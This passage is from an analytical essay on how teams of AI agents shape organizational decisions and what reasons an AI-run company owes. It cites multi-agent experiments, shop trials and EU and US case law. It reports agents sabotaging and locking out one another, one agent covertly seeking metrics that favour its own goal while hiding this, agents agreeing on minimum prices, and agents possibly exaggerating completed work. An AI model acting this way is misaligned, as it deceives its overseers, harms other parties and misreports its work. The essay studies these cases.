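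Some of the disagreement may be error, since the longer logs averaged 33 steps and the specialists spent about half an hour on each. They could also blame as many steps as they liked, which makes full agreement less likely than if each had to pick one. Still, In and colleagues have a good case for ranking steps by how many experts blame them instead of treating only one answer as correct.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) also marks every step that contributed to a failure, rather than just one. If an agent repeats a search that has already failed, for example, every repetition counts. The study excludes runs that failed only because a search service kept timing out, since no agent was at fault. That makes sense for improving agents, but someone who wants to know why an outcome came about would have to include those runs.

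Defining a root cause as the earliest decisive step leads to an odd result for the furniture maker's rules. The company would still take on small suppliers if it had never introduced a financial check, so that first change counts as the root cause. Whoever introduced the check would be blamed for the policy, although a dated list of all five changes would show that it also depended on the later exemption and the new software.

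## Do AI agents make an organization's choices more deliberate or more emergent?

The furniture maker shut out small suppliers because whoever ordered the new payment software overlooked an exemption from the year before. An AI agent in the same job could have read every purchasing rule before changing anything, and might have noticed the exemption. But if its instructions had covered only the split orders that buyers were using to avoid the check, it might have made the same mistake.

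AI agents could make an organization's choices more deliberate or more emergent. Cohen and colleagues defined an organized anarchy by its unclear goals, poorly understood methods and shifting participants, and agents can ease or worsen each of these conditions.

### Written goals

An agent usually starts work with a written goal. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) compares companies with groups of AI agents. Managers set a company's goals, and employees' incentives depend on things like their contracts and how visible their work is. A user or provider sets the goals for a group of agents, whose incentives come from a reward function, the formula that scores what they do. Agents also have no careers to protect, whereas a purchasing director may push a rule through to impress the board and never admit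 it. But a performance score, like the one that rewarded the purchasing agent for a short list, can have a similar effect to career ambition.

Written goals make reasons easier to find, but only if the goals are compatible. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. The experiment consisted of 120 four-hour episodes per model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended when one agent locked the others out or never settled.

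Each agent had a clear goal, but nobody had decided which language the program should end up in. If it ended up in Rust because the Rust agent had locked the others out, someone who asked why would find three written instructions. One mentions Rust, but it doesn't explain the outcome.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the matter with a tournament to see which version performed best. In one, the Rust agent won and the others gave up the goals their users had given them. The Rust agent had looked for criteria that would seem neutral and still favour Rust, and its private reasoning included a warning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". In this it resembles the employee who misreported a view on safety to keep a pay rise. Yet "Rust performed best" looks like a good reason, and it passes the procedural test, since the agents agreed on a criterion and then accepted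 a result that two of them had not wanted.

Anthropic also had groups of three to eight agents compete as sellers with identical costs, each trying to maximize its own profit. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and an investigator could find the messages in which they made that decision. Agents without one still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. They reached a common price without an agreement, through what Lindblom called partisan mutual adjustment.

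### Methods that nobody laid down

Huising's teams found that much of their organizations' work followed processes nobody had designed. Ethan Mollick, who writes One Useful Thing, argued in 2025 that companies might not need to map these processes before handing work to AI agents. He drew on computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson" that, given enough computing power, programs that learn for themselves tend to beat programs built on human expertise. AlphaZero, for example, learned to beat people at chess by playing against itself, with no prior knowledge of the game.

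Mollick asked two AI agents for a chart comparing the best human chess players with the best computers. The developers of Manus had given it hundreds of lines of instructions, including how to write a to-do list. OpenAI had instead trained ChatGPT agent on the quality of its final results. Manus wrote its list and worked through it, while ChatGPT agent followed no visible script. ChatGPT agent found better sources for one of the ratings, and when Mollick asked for a spreadsheet, its version worked and Manus's had errors. This was an informal comparison of two agents from 2025, but it illustrates his argument that a company could define a good sales report, train agents to produce one, and let them find their own paths through the organization. Those paths might be more efficient than the ones employees use, but also more opaque. Mollick left open the possibility that "the Garbage Can wins"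 because organizations are too intricate for agents that don't understand them.

If Mollick is right, a company could have a clear reason for wanting a result but no reason for how it achieves it. Suppose the furniture maker trains an agent only to keep the factory stocked at low cost, and the agent learns to avoid firms that answer emails slowly. If the hinge firm lost its orders this way, its owner could search for a rule about emails and never find one, because the agent learned the habit from rewards in training.

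Agents can also learn to divide up work. Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Agentic Organization*, trained a model to act as an organizer that hands parts of a problem to copies of itself, keeps thinking, and collects their results when it needs them. The training rewarded correct answers, correctly formatted instructions and keeping several copies busy at once. The model took 28% less time than a method in which copies work separately and combine their answers at the end, and was more accurate on mathematics. When trained only on number puzzles, it could also divide up the work of solving a Sudoku.

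This training did not reward the model for having a reason to divide a problem one way rather than another. But the organizer writes out each assignment, so a reader can at least see how it divided the problem. Mollick's opaque paths may therefore leave a better record than the unofficial routes Huising's teams had to map, if the company keeps the text.

### Participants that forget, and participants that think alike

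Employees miss meetings, and when they leave, they take what they know with them. An agent can lose track of what it was doing even while it stays in its job, because it can consider only a limited amount of text at once (its *context window*). When Anthropic had an agent run a small shop in its office, it gave the agent a note-taking tool because the shop's full history would not have fit in the context window.

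*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, an agent that manages a shop in San Francisco, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten a policy it had written itself, and somebody had to remind it. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended the dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out.

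The employee's lateness is a good candidate for the operative reason. It explains why Luna recommended dismissing this employee rather than a punctual one, but not why Luna did so after 23 shifts rather than 15. The timing may have depended on when somebody reminded Luna of its policy. The policy could not constrain what the shop did while Luna had forgotten it, so during that time it would have failed the procedural test for being the shop's own reason.

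In another way, agents are more stable than employees. A new copy of the same model, with the same notes, will probably behave much like the one it replaces, so it matters less who is present. But copies also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started building a game at once, and 18 gave their separate versions of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity flooded it with requests to get their own jobs done. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Each agent had an understandable reason to repeat its request, but none was trying to jam the system.

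Similar errors also make agreement less informative. Suppose five agents vote on whether to keep the hinge firm, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, it will be wrong 20% of the time, and every vote will be unanimous. So when an investigator sees that five agents agreed, their agreement may be no better evidence than one agent's vote.

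Uniform behaviour can also look like a plan. Someone who found 18 identical names might reasonably infer that the agents had agreed on the name or been told to use it. One way to check is to give the same task to a single agent working alone. If it usually chooses the same name, the match needs no further explanation. Anthropic expects agents outside its experiments to vary more, since they will have different histories and come from different companies.

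Agents that do discuss a choice can still miss the best reason for it. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents showed which was right. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of people have the same difficulty because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

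The transcript of such a meeting could accurately show why the agents chose one candidate. But to explain why they did not choose the better one, an investigator would need a fact that one agent knew and may never have mentioned. The organization would therefore need to keep the information each agent started with, as well as every message.

### Data scientists in the garbage can

Researchers have begun to add AI to the garbage can model, starting with the people who build AI systems. Joshi and Chakraborty's *AI in the Garbage Cans* draws on a 2018–2020 study of three large banks, with 67 formal interviews and 600 hours of observation and informal interviews. Bank managers thought a rational choice meant starting with a problem and then looking for a solution. Data scientists first looked for patterns in the data and then for business problems those patterns might solve, so in the original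 model's terms, they arrived with solutions that had no problems yet.

In the simulation based on this study, managers and data scientists put energy into problems, as in the 1972 program. The more strongly they favour their own approaches, the more of this energy conflict wastes. Random inefficiency wasted more energy than conflict did in four of the five simulated problems with published results. The results are weak evidence about banks because the rules of the model guarantee that conflict wastes energy. This version of the simulation also contains no AI, which Joshi and Chakraborty planned to add later.

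*Data Scientists in the Garbage Cans* (Joshi, Chakraborty and Zbaracki, 2025) models generative AI as a mediator between data scientists and their colleagues. In the model, adding data scientists reduced the share of decisions that resolved problems and increased the shares made before problems were attached to them (oversight) or after the problems had moved elsewhere (flight). If real organizations behave this way, hiring data scientists would leave fewer choices with a reason that anyone could reconstruct. When the model no longer tied people's way of thinking to their job, they produced more novel results but had more trouble coordinating, so they were less effective when their approaches clashed.

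Generative AI helped the groups converge when their approaches were moderately diverse, but not when they were extremely diverse. This modestly supports the view that AI makes choices more orderly, although people can converge on an option without solving the problem that led them to discuss it. The AI in this model mediates between people, so the result may not apply to a company where agents do most of the work.

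### When structure makes a difference

Mollick's argument suggests giving agents a target and letting them work out how to reach it. Waites takes nearly the opposite view in *Artificial Organisations* (2026). Human institutions get reliable results from unreliable people by separating their duties and having them check one another, and Waites thinks groups of AI agents should work the same way.

His example is a system for writing documents. One agent, the Composer, writes a draft. The Corroborator checks it against the sources, and the Critic judges its argument without seeing the sources. An employee told not to look at a file might do so anyway, but the software gives the Critic no way to open the sources. The system completed 69% of 474 tasks, and the Corroborator classified 52% of the documents it reviewed as fabricated. Quality scores rose by an average of 79% between the first submission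 and the accepted version.

In one case, the agents had a task they could not complete without inventing material. Over five rounds of criticism, they went from trying to invent it to refusing and suggesting alternatives. Nobody had told them to refuse, so the refusal was emergent, even though it came from a carefully designed system. It is still easy to trace, because the system's records show how each round of criticism led to the next.

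Waites did not compare this system with a less structured one, and all its agents came from one model family. The system also drafted the paper about itself, with Waites directing and correcting it. The numbers show that the checks caught a lot of fabrication, but they don't measure how much better the finished documents were than a single agent's would have been.

Other experiments suggest that telling agents about a structure is not enough. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. Some groups were only told to form teams, others were told which teams to form, and in a third set one agent acted as CEO and assigned work to the rest. These instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad.

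The choice of model mattered much more. Groups of 80 Sonnet 4.6 agents and 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but completed few of them because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by staying out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested one feature of an organization chart by labelling one agent in a team as accountable for the result. They gave the label to a Chair, gave it to a Critic, or removed it. Under some methods of working together, such as voting, the program never used the label, and moving it made no difference beyond chance. Under another method, the accountable agent wrote the final answer, and moving the label from the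 Chair to the Critic raised the average score on a set of questions from 0.34 to 0.42. The score improved in all three repeats.

The label mattered because the Chair and the Critic ran on different models, so moving it changed which model wrote the answer. Chen and colleagues could not predict which placement would be best, and each test used only ten questions. Still, the experiment shows why an investigator would have to check which agent wrote the furniture maker's final list. Even if the company's chart names one agent as accountable for suppliers, that agent may have had nothing to do with dropping the hinge firm.

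Teams of agents are not always worthwhile, either. None of the methods Chen and colleagues tested beat the best single model. They add that coordination failures can make results worse, citing *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) by Cemri and colleagues.

Organizational structures are harder to sustain over longer projects. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (Zhu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) simulated a year at a software company with 15 agents, arranged as a boss, managers and workers in three departments. The agents broke the annual goal into quarterly, monthly and weekly plans. Each plan recorded which larger plan it came from, and each result recorded who had produced it and what earlier work it relied on, so someone could trace almost any task to the goal it served. This arrangement is close to what Mintzberg and Waters called a planned strategy.

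How well the plans survived depended on the model:

| Model | Weekly goals met on time | Weekly goals met eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.3% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.4% | 95.3% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 57.8% | 68.2% |

Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, could not produce plans structured enough to assess. Weaker models also kept giving work to a few roles and neglecting others, although the chart allowed them to spread it more widely. These are old models, and current ones would probably do better. Zhu and colleagues estimated completion from summaries of the work, so an agent that exaggerated what it had done might have scored too high.

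These experiments suggest that a structure makes choices more deliberate when it controls what agents can see, what they must check and who writes the final version. Giving agents titles or telling them to cooperate seems to have much less effect.

### One goal and a way to check it

Teams of AI agents have had their clearest successes on projects with a single goal and a reliable test of success. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and in 2026 Claude agents wrote a version of the proof that a computer can check line by line. Anthropic reports that the agents took 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to its technical account, people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was a one-line statement of the goal.

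Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that linked each statement to the smaller ones it depended on, so any agent could see what still needed a proof.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports a second attempt without that platform or a researcher directing the work. One lead agent and 999 helpers received 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 results from the first project. The lead had to divide up the work, but nobody told the agents how else to organize themselves. They used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. They took 28.7 hours, and their proof was one-seventh as long as the first.

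The new team had a newer model and some of the earlier results, so its speed does not show that a hierarchy of 1,000 agents is a good way to organize. But the project is a good example of how choices can be both deliberate and emergent. People chose the theorem and the 59 milestones on the way to it, and a program checked each proof. The agents worked out most of the rest among themselves. A helper may have proved a particular statement because it claimed it first, and another could probably have done it just as well. Mintzberg and Waters would call this an umbrella strategy.

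Constant interruptions don't seem to prevent such projects from succeeding. In Carlini, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents worked over nearly 2,000 sessions to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The project cost $20,000, and the compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor. Tests can show whether a compiler works, so an agent starting a new session can find out what is still broken even if it knows little about earlier sessions. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026) reports the company's claim that a much larger team solved the problem in 88 hours. Mathematicians outside OpenAI had not yet reviewed the proof at the time.

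Agents can also divide up a project without a leader. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same instruction, to look for security flaws in 15 pieces of open-source software. The agents built their own tools and began to specialize in different kinds of flaw. Anthropic had set the goal, but nobody had assigned the specialties.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether communication helps agents. The agents had no assigned roles and shared their work through a common folder. On a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team of any given size succeeded about as often as four times as many agents working separately. A team of four also wrote a 1,957-byte program for recognizing handwritten digits, compared with 2,461 bytes for the best human solution. But agents working separately may do better when computing power is limited.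 They may also do better when there is no clear measure of progress, because a team then can't easily tell whether the idea it has converged on is good or just popular.

### Businesses with many aims

A business rarely has a single goal and a clear way to tell whether it has met it. A shopkeeper wants to make money, please customers, treat staff fairly and avoid trouble, and often has to choose between these aims without ever learning which choice was right.

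In the first phase of Anthropic's shop trial, an agent called Claudius ran the business alone. It lost money, and employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a steep loss, The Decoder reports. In the second phase, Anthropic added a CEO agent, Seymour Cash, that could set targets for Claudius. The shop became profitable. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder, although the CEO agent struggled to assert its authority.

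It is hard to say how much the CEO agent contributed, because the second phase also had newer models and better tools. A summary of *Project Vend* credits procedures and price checks more than pressure from the CEO agent, which fits the experiments on structure. If Claudius has to check what an item costs before quoting a price, the shop's records can show why it charged that price, but a monthly revenue target doesn't explain any single price.

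Vague requests caused a different problem. When employees were discussing what to call the CEO agent, Claudius confused choosing a name with electing a new CEO, and nearly gave the job to an employee before people intervened. If they hadn't, the shop would have gained a new CEO through a vote that participants understood differently.

Other AI-run businesses have had mixed results. Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic on the shop, gave an agent a lease, a budget and full authority to run a café in Stockholm. The café did very well in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The San Francisco shop that Luna manages was losing money and had few customers in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). These results are weak evidence of how deliberate the choices were, since a business can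 do badly while following a plan exactly, or succeed by luck.

For a project with one goal and a reliable test, agents probably make the main outcome more deliberate, because somebody has to state the goal before the agents start, and the test keeps them working towards it. For a business with many aims, there is no good evidence that agents make its choices more deliberate overall. They remove some sources of emergent outcomes, such as people's competing career interests, but add others. Instructions may conflict, policies may drop out of an agent's memory, and copies of one model may all make the same choice.

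Nobody appears to have measured whether AI agents make an organization's choices more deliberate or more emergent. Researchers have counted completed tasks, accepted changes and profits, but not how many of an organization's outcomes somebody intended beforehand. None of these studies reports how often a different order of messages would have led to a different choice. They also lack the comparison the question requires, between AI agents and people doing the same work in the same structure.

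Researchers could start cheaply by repeating the experiment by Knudsen and colleagues in Odense and Venice with AI agents in place of the human players, keeping the same problems in the same order. If the agents made a smaller share of their choices by flight or oversight than the human groups did, this would suggest that they are better than people at sticking with difficult problems. Researchers could then make the goals conflict, limit the agents' memories or use several different models, and see which change raises that share most.

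## Is it coherent to demand the reason from an AI-run organization?

Nobody yet knows how often AI agents produce outcomes that no one chose, but people who lose a contract or a job because of one will still ask for the reason. Whether the demand makes sense depends on whether they want a *report* of what a decision-maker had in mind, an *explanation* of what produced the outcome, or a *commitment* to a justification that the organization will stand by from now on.

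Suppose the furniture maker's AI agents have dropped the hinge firm under the rule that removes suppliers with sales below €80,000. The company could answer all three demands in one letter:

| Demand | Answer | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Report | "None of our agents considered whether to keep buying from you." | A message in which an agent weighed exactly that |
| Explanation | "A rule removes small suppliers unless an agent asks for an exception, and our purchasing agent scores better with a short list." | Reruns without the rule in which the firm loses its place just as often |
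| Commitment | "We have now looked at the rule and are keeping it, because a small supplier costs us more to manage than it saves us." | Other small suppliers that cost as much to manage and keep their places |

Demanding a report of the reason assumes that someone made the decision. The owner can sensibly demand one, since he can't know beforehand whether anyone did. But if nobody decided, the company can only tell him so, and it makes no sense for him to insist on a better answer. Demanding an explanation doesn't require that assumption, because every outcome has causes, although the company may be unable to find them.

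The company can also make a commitment now, whether or not anyone made a decision in the past, as long as someone with enough authority to bind the agents makes it. But that commitment doesn't explain why the hinge firm lost its place. If the company wrote "we stopped buying from you because small suppliers cost too much to manage", it would be falsely reporting its new commitment as the reason it stopped buying.

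### Judging an agency by what it said

Courts have long had to decide which of these answers a public body owes. The leading American case is *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The US Supreme Court was reviewing an order by the SEC, the agency that regulates financial markets. While the SEC was considering plans to reorganize a utility company, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. Under the final plan, those shares would have given them more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The SEC found no fraud, but it ruled that the managers could get back only what they had paid, plus 4% interest. It said it was applying principles courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

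The Supreme Court found that courts had laid down no such rule. The SEC then argued instead that it knew from experience how much control managers have over the timing of a reorganization. The majority accepted that such grounds might have justified an order, but the SEC had not relied on them when it acted, and its action had to be "measured by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

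This is a demand that an organization commit to its stated reasons. The Court held the SEC to the grounds in its published opinion, whatever the commissioners had privately thought. Congress had assigned such policy judgments to the SEC, so neither a court nor the SEC's lawyers could make one for it afterwards. In an AI-run company, an agent that answers complaints would be in much the same position as those lawyers. It might write a better argument than anyone had considered at the time, but under a similar rule the company could not rely on it.

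American courts do not apply the rule to everyone. An appeals court will usually uphold a lower court's correct result even if the lower court gave the wrong reason. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* adds that the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal laws on grounds that Congress never stated.

### A reason that did not match the evidence

In 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US commerce secretary, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. Government experts expected the question to cause an undercount of about 6.5 million people. Ross said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. He gave this reason when he acted, so the *Chenery* rule alone did not bar the government from relying on it.

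The evidence suggested that Ross had taken steps to add the citizenship question a week into his tenure, with no concern for enforcing the Voting Rights Act, according to the summary in Justia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). His staff had tried to get other agencies to request the data before turning to the voting rights rationale. The Supreme Court voted five to four to send the decision back. The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts called the stated reason "contrived" and wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions".

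Here the Court demanded a report as well as a commitment, because the official rationale had to bear some relation to what Ross had acted on. But Roberts accepted that an agency may have further, unstated reasons, and the Court could reject the voting rights rationale without establishing Ross's real reason. The Court also held that asking about citizenship violated neither the Constitution's census clause nor the Census Act, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York*. The same question might therefore have survived with a more honest explanation.

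Justice Samuel Alito thought even this went too far. WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* quotes him as writing that judges have no authority to ask whether the reasons Ross gave were "his only reasons or his real reasons". His objection would be stronger if courts had to guess what Ross was thinking, but they had a dated record of what he and his staff had done. An AI-run company could keep a much fuller record. That record could also show that nobody had decided, in which case any statement of what the company "had in mind" would fail the test that Ross's failed.

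### Does a legislature have an intention?

When a law is unclear, judges often ask what the legislature intended. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1992 that Congress is "a 'they,' not an 'it'", and that legislative intent is therefore a contradiction in terms. His argument draws on the fact that majorities can go round in circles. Suppose three legislators have these preferences about plastic bags:

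| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator A | Ban | Tax | No law |
| Legislator B | Tax | No law | Ban |
| Legislator C | No law | Ban | Tax |

Two of the three prefer a ban to a tax, two prefer a tax to no law, and two prefer no law to a ban. If they vote first between a ban and a tax, and then between the winner and no law, they get no law. If they start with a tax against no law, they get a ban, and if they start with a ban against no law, they get a tax. So if everyone votes for what they prefer at each stage, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. Saying that the legislature "wanted a tax" would hide the effect of that order.

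The legal philosopher Richard Ekins defended the idea of legislative intent in *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012). On his account, all members of a legislature, including those who lose a vote, share an intention to make law through the chamber's procedures. A bill sets out a plan they can all read. When it passes, the chamber acts on that plan, so the chamber's intention lies in the public proposal rather than in the sum of members' private wishes.

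Ekins answers the problem of circular majorities well. The order of the votes may explain why the tax won, but the bill still sets out what is taxed and perhaps what the tax is for, and judges can hold the legislature to that. Shepsle is more convincing about why the law passed. Legislator A voted for the tax only because a ban was no longer available, and nobody could learn this from the bill. A judge applying the law can therefore ask for the legislature's intention in Ekins's sense, but a historian who wants to know why the members voted as they did has to look at each member's reasons.

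On Ekins's account, the furniture maker would not have an intention to exclude small suppliers, because nobody ever proposed excluding them. A group of AI agents that voted on a written proposal might have an intention in his sense, but agents whose separate messages happened to produce the same result would not.

### What European law requires

The European Union has rules specifically for automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how the firm had arrived at the assessment. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that the firm had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how.

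The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. A firm that considers the information a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

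This is a demand for explanation. The word "actually" rules out a justification that merely sounds plausible, and the suggestion about different data amounts to asking what made a difference to the outcome. The firm can comply even if no person considered the customer's case.

The suggestion works less well when AI agents interact. Under the furniture maker's sales rule, the company could tell the hinge firm's owner that he would probably have kept his place with sales of €80,000. But in the version of the company where the list had only 30 places, he lost his place because another agent's message arrived late. A letter that described only his data, or how it could have been different, would have left out that cause.

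An explanation also doesn't show that an outcome was justified. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes work by three researchers in Germany who concluded that the most popular methods of explaining AI decisions cannot show whether a decision was wrong. Someone who has learned that her postcode lowered her credit score may still want to know why postcodes should count. EU consumer credit rules that apply from 20 November 2026 partly address this. According to SmarterArticles, consumers can ask the lender to explain and review a decision that involved automated processing. If the lender reviews its refusal and upholds it, the lender has committed itself to that decision, whatever originally produced it.

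Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organization bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* explains that she can ask what role the system played and what "the main elements of the decision" were. This is mostly a demand for explanation. Where a manager made the final choice, it also comes close to a demand for a report, since the main elements would presumably include what the manager considered.

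Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but not Article 86. However, it also postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how useful the right will be before then. A commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that its practical effect may be limited anyway, because EU data protection law already contains a similar right.

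Both rights also apply only if there is a decision. Suppose an AI system ranks 400 job applications and a recruiter reads the top 30, so nobody ever rejects the applicant in 212th place. The Court of Justice held in an earlier case that a credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender gives it a determining role, and a court might treat the ranking the same way. The two rights probably wouldn't help the owner of the hinge firm, because data protection law protects people rather than companies, and choosing suppliers is not one of the AI Act's high-risk uses.

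### Do duties to give reasons produce invented ones?

An organization that must give reasons may make them up. When the *Chenery* case went back to the SEC, the agency reconsidered the problem and "reached the same result", according to Casebriefs' *SEC v. Chenery Corp*. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. Justice Hugo Black had dissented from the first ruling, writing that the Court could make the SEC "use more words", but that these would hardly make its purpose clearer. He also warned that courts could bog agencies down by demanding detailed findings.

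The census case is worse, because Ross's staff went looking for an agency that would supply a reason. AI agents make such reasons easier to get, since they can write a fluent rationale for almost any outcome in seconds. If nobody decided and a court still demanded a report of the reason, it would be asking for a confabulation or a lie.

The philosopher Victoria McGeer's account of how people explain themselves offers a partial reply. When a woman says she avoids sugar for the sake of her teeth, we usually think she is describing her state of mind. On McGeer's *regulative* view, she is also giving herself something to live up to. If she orders cake, her friends will be puzzled, and she will have to explain herself or change her behavior. People learn from childhood to act in line with what they say about themselves, which is a large part of why their explanations are useful to others. A stated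 reason can therefore be a good guide to what someone will do even if it began as a guess.

On this view, the SEC's second order changed more than the wording. It rested the decision on the agency's own judgment about managers who trade during a reorganization, and the next company in that position could hold the agency to that judgment. The hinge firm's owner could likewise watch how the furniture maker treats other small suppliers. If he had access to its agents, he could also present them with an invented small supplier that costs almost nothing to manage. If they dropped that supplier too, management costs would not be the reason the company acts on now.

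McGeer's view supports demanding a commitment from an organization, but not demanding a report of why it acted. A company that invents a reason and then sticks to it has still given a false account of the past. Many official rationales are also too vague to bind anyone. "We regularly review our supplier base to ensure value" is compatible with keeping or dropping every supplier.

The view also assumes that a speaker remembers what she said and minds being caught contradicting it. An AI agent may not remember, as when Luna forgot its own shop policy. If one of the furniture maker's agents writes to the hinge firm's owner and the purchasing agent never sees the letter, the stated reason won't constrain the purchasing agent's choices. Someone would have to add the reason to that agent's instructions or to software that blocks conflicting choices.

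### Making reasons exist beforehand

A company could avoid some of these problems by making sure that each important choice has a decider and a reason before it is carried out. The furniture maker might name three *decision points*: dropping a supplier, changing a purchasing rule, and signing a contract worth more than €50,000. For each, it would assign one agent or person to decide. The software would block the action until the decider had recorded the options, the reason for the choice, and what would have led to a different one.

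The last item makes the record easier to check. "We are dropping this firm because it delivers late, and would keep it if nine in ten deliveries came on time" is a prediction that investigators can test by rerunning the decision with better delivery figures.

The record can still be wrong. Reasoning models often leave out what influenced their answers, and an agent could choose first and then fill in the form. The designated decider may also only be approving what others have already decided, as senior officials in Weiss's study often felt they were. The company should give the designated agent the relevant information and the power to refuse, and check occasionally whether it ever refuses.

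Decision points also take time. Suppose the furniture maker's agents make 2,000 changes to orders, prices and stock levels a day. A human overseer who spent five minutes on each could review 96 in an eight-hour day, or just under 5%. Another AI agent could review them faster, but work that depended on a change would still have to wait for the review, and a reviewer running on the same model as the agents might overlook the same things they did. The company would have to reserve decision points for the choices that matter most or are hardest to reverse.

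That leaves a gap, because small changes can add up between decision points. Suppose any cut of more than 10% in a supplier's weekly orders requires a recorded reason. The purchasing agent cuts the hinge orders by 5% every week, each time because there are slightly too many hinges in stock. After a year the orders are down to 7% of their original level (0.95⁵² ≈ 0.07), and the hinge firm has lost nearly all its business with the company without anyone having to record a reason.

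A running total would catch this case. If the company required a decision once orders had fallen 25% below their level at the last recorded decision, the purchasing agent would have to stop in the sixth week (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). But the company can only keep running totals of things somebody has thought to measure. When people at the furniture maker changed its rules for suppliers five times, they could have given a sensible reason at a decision point for each change. To notice the combined effect, somebody would have had to count how many small firms the company was still taking on.
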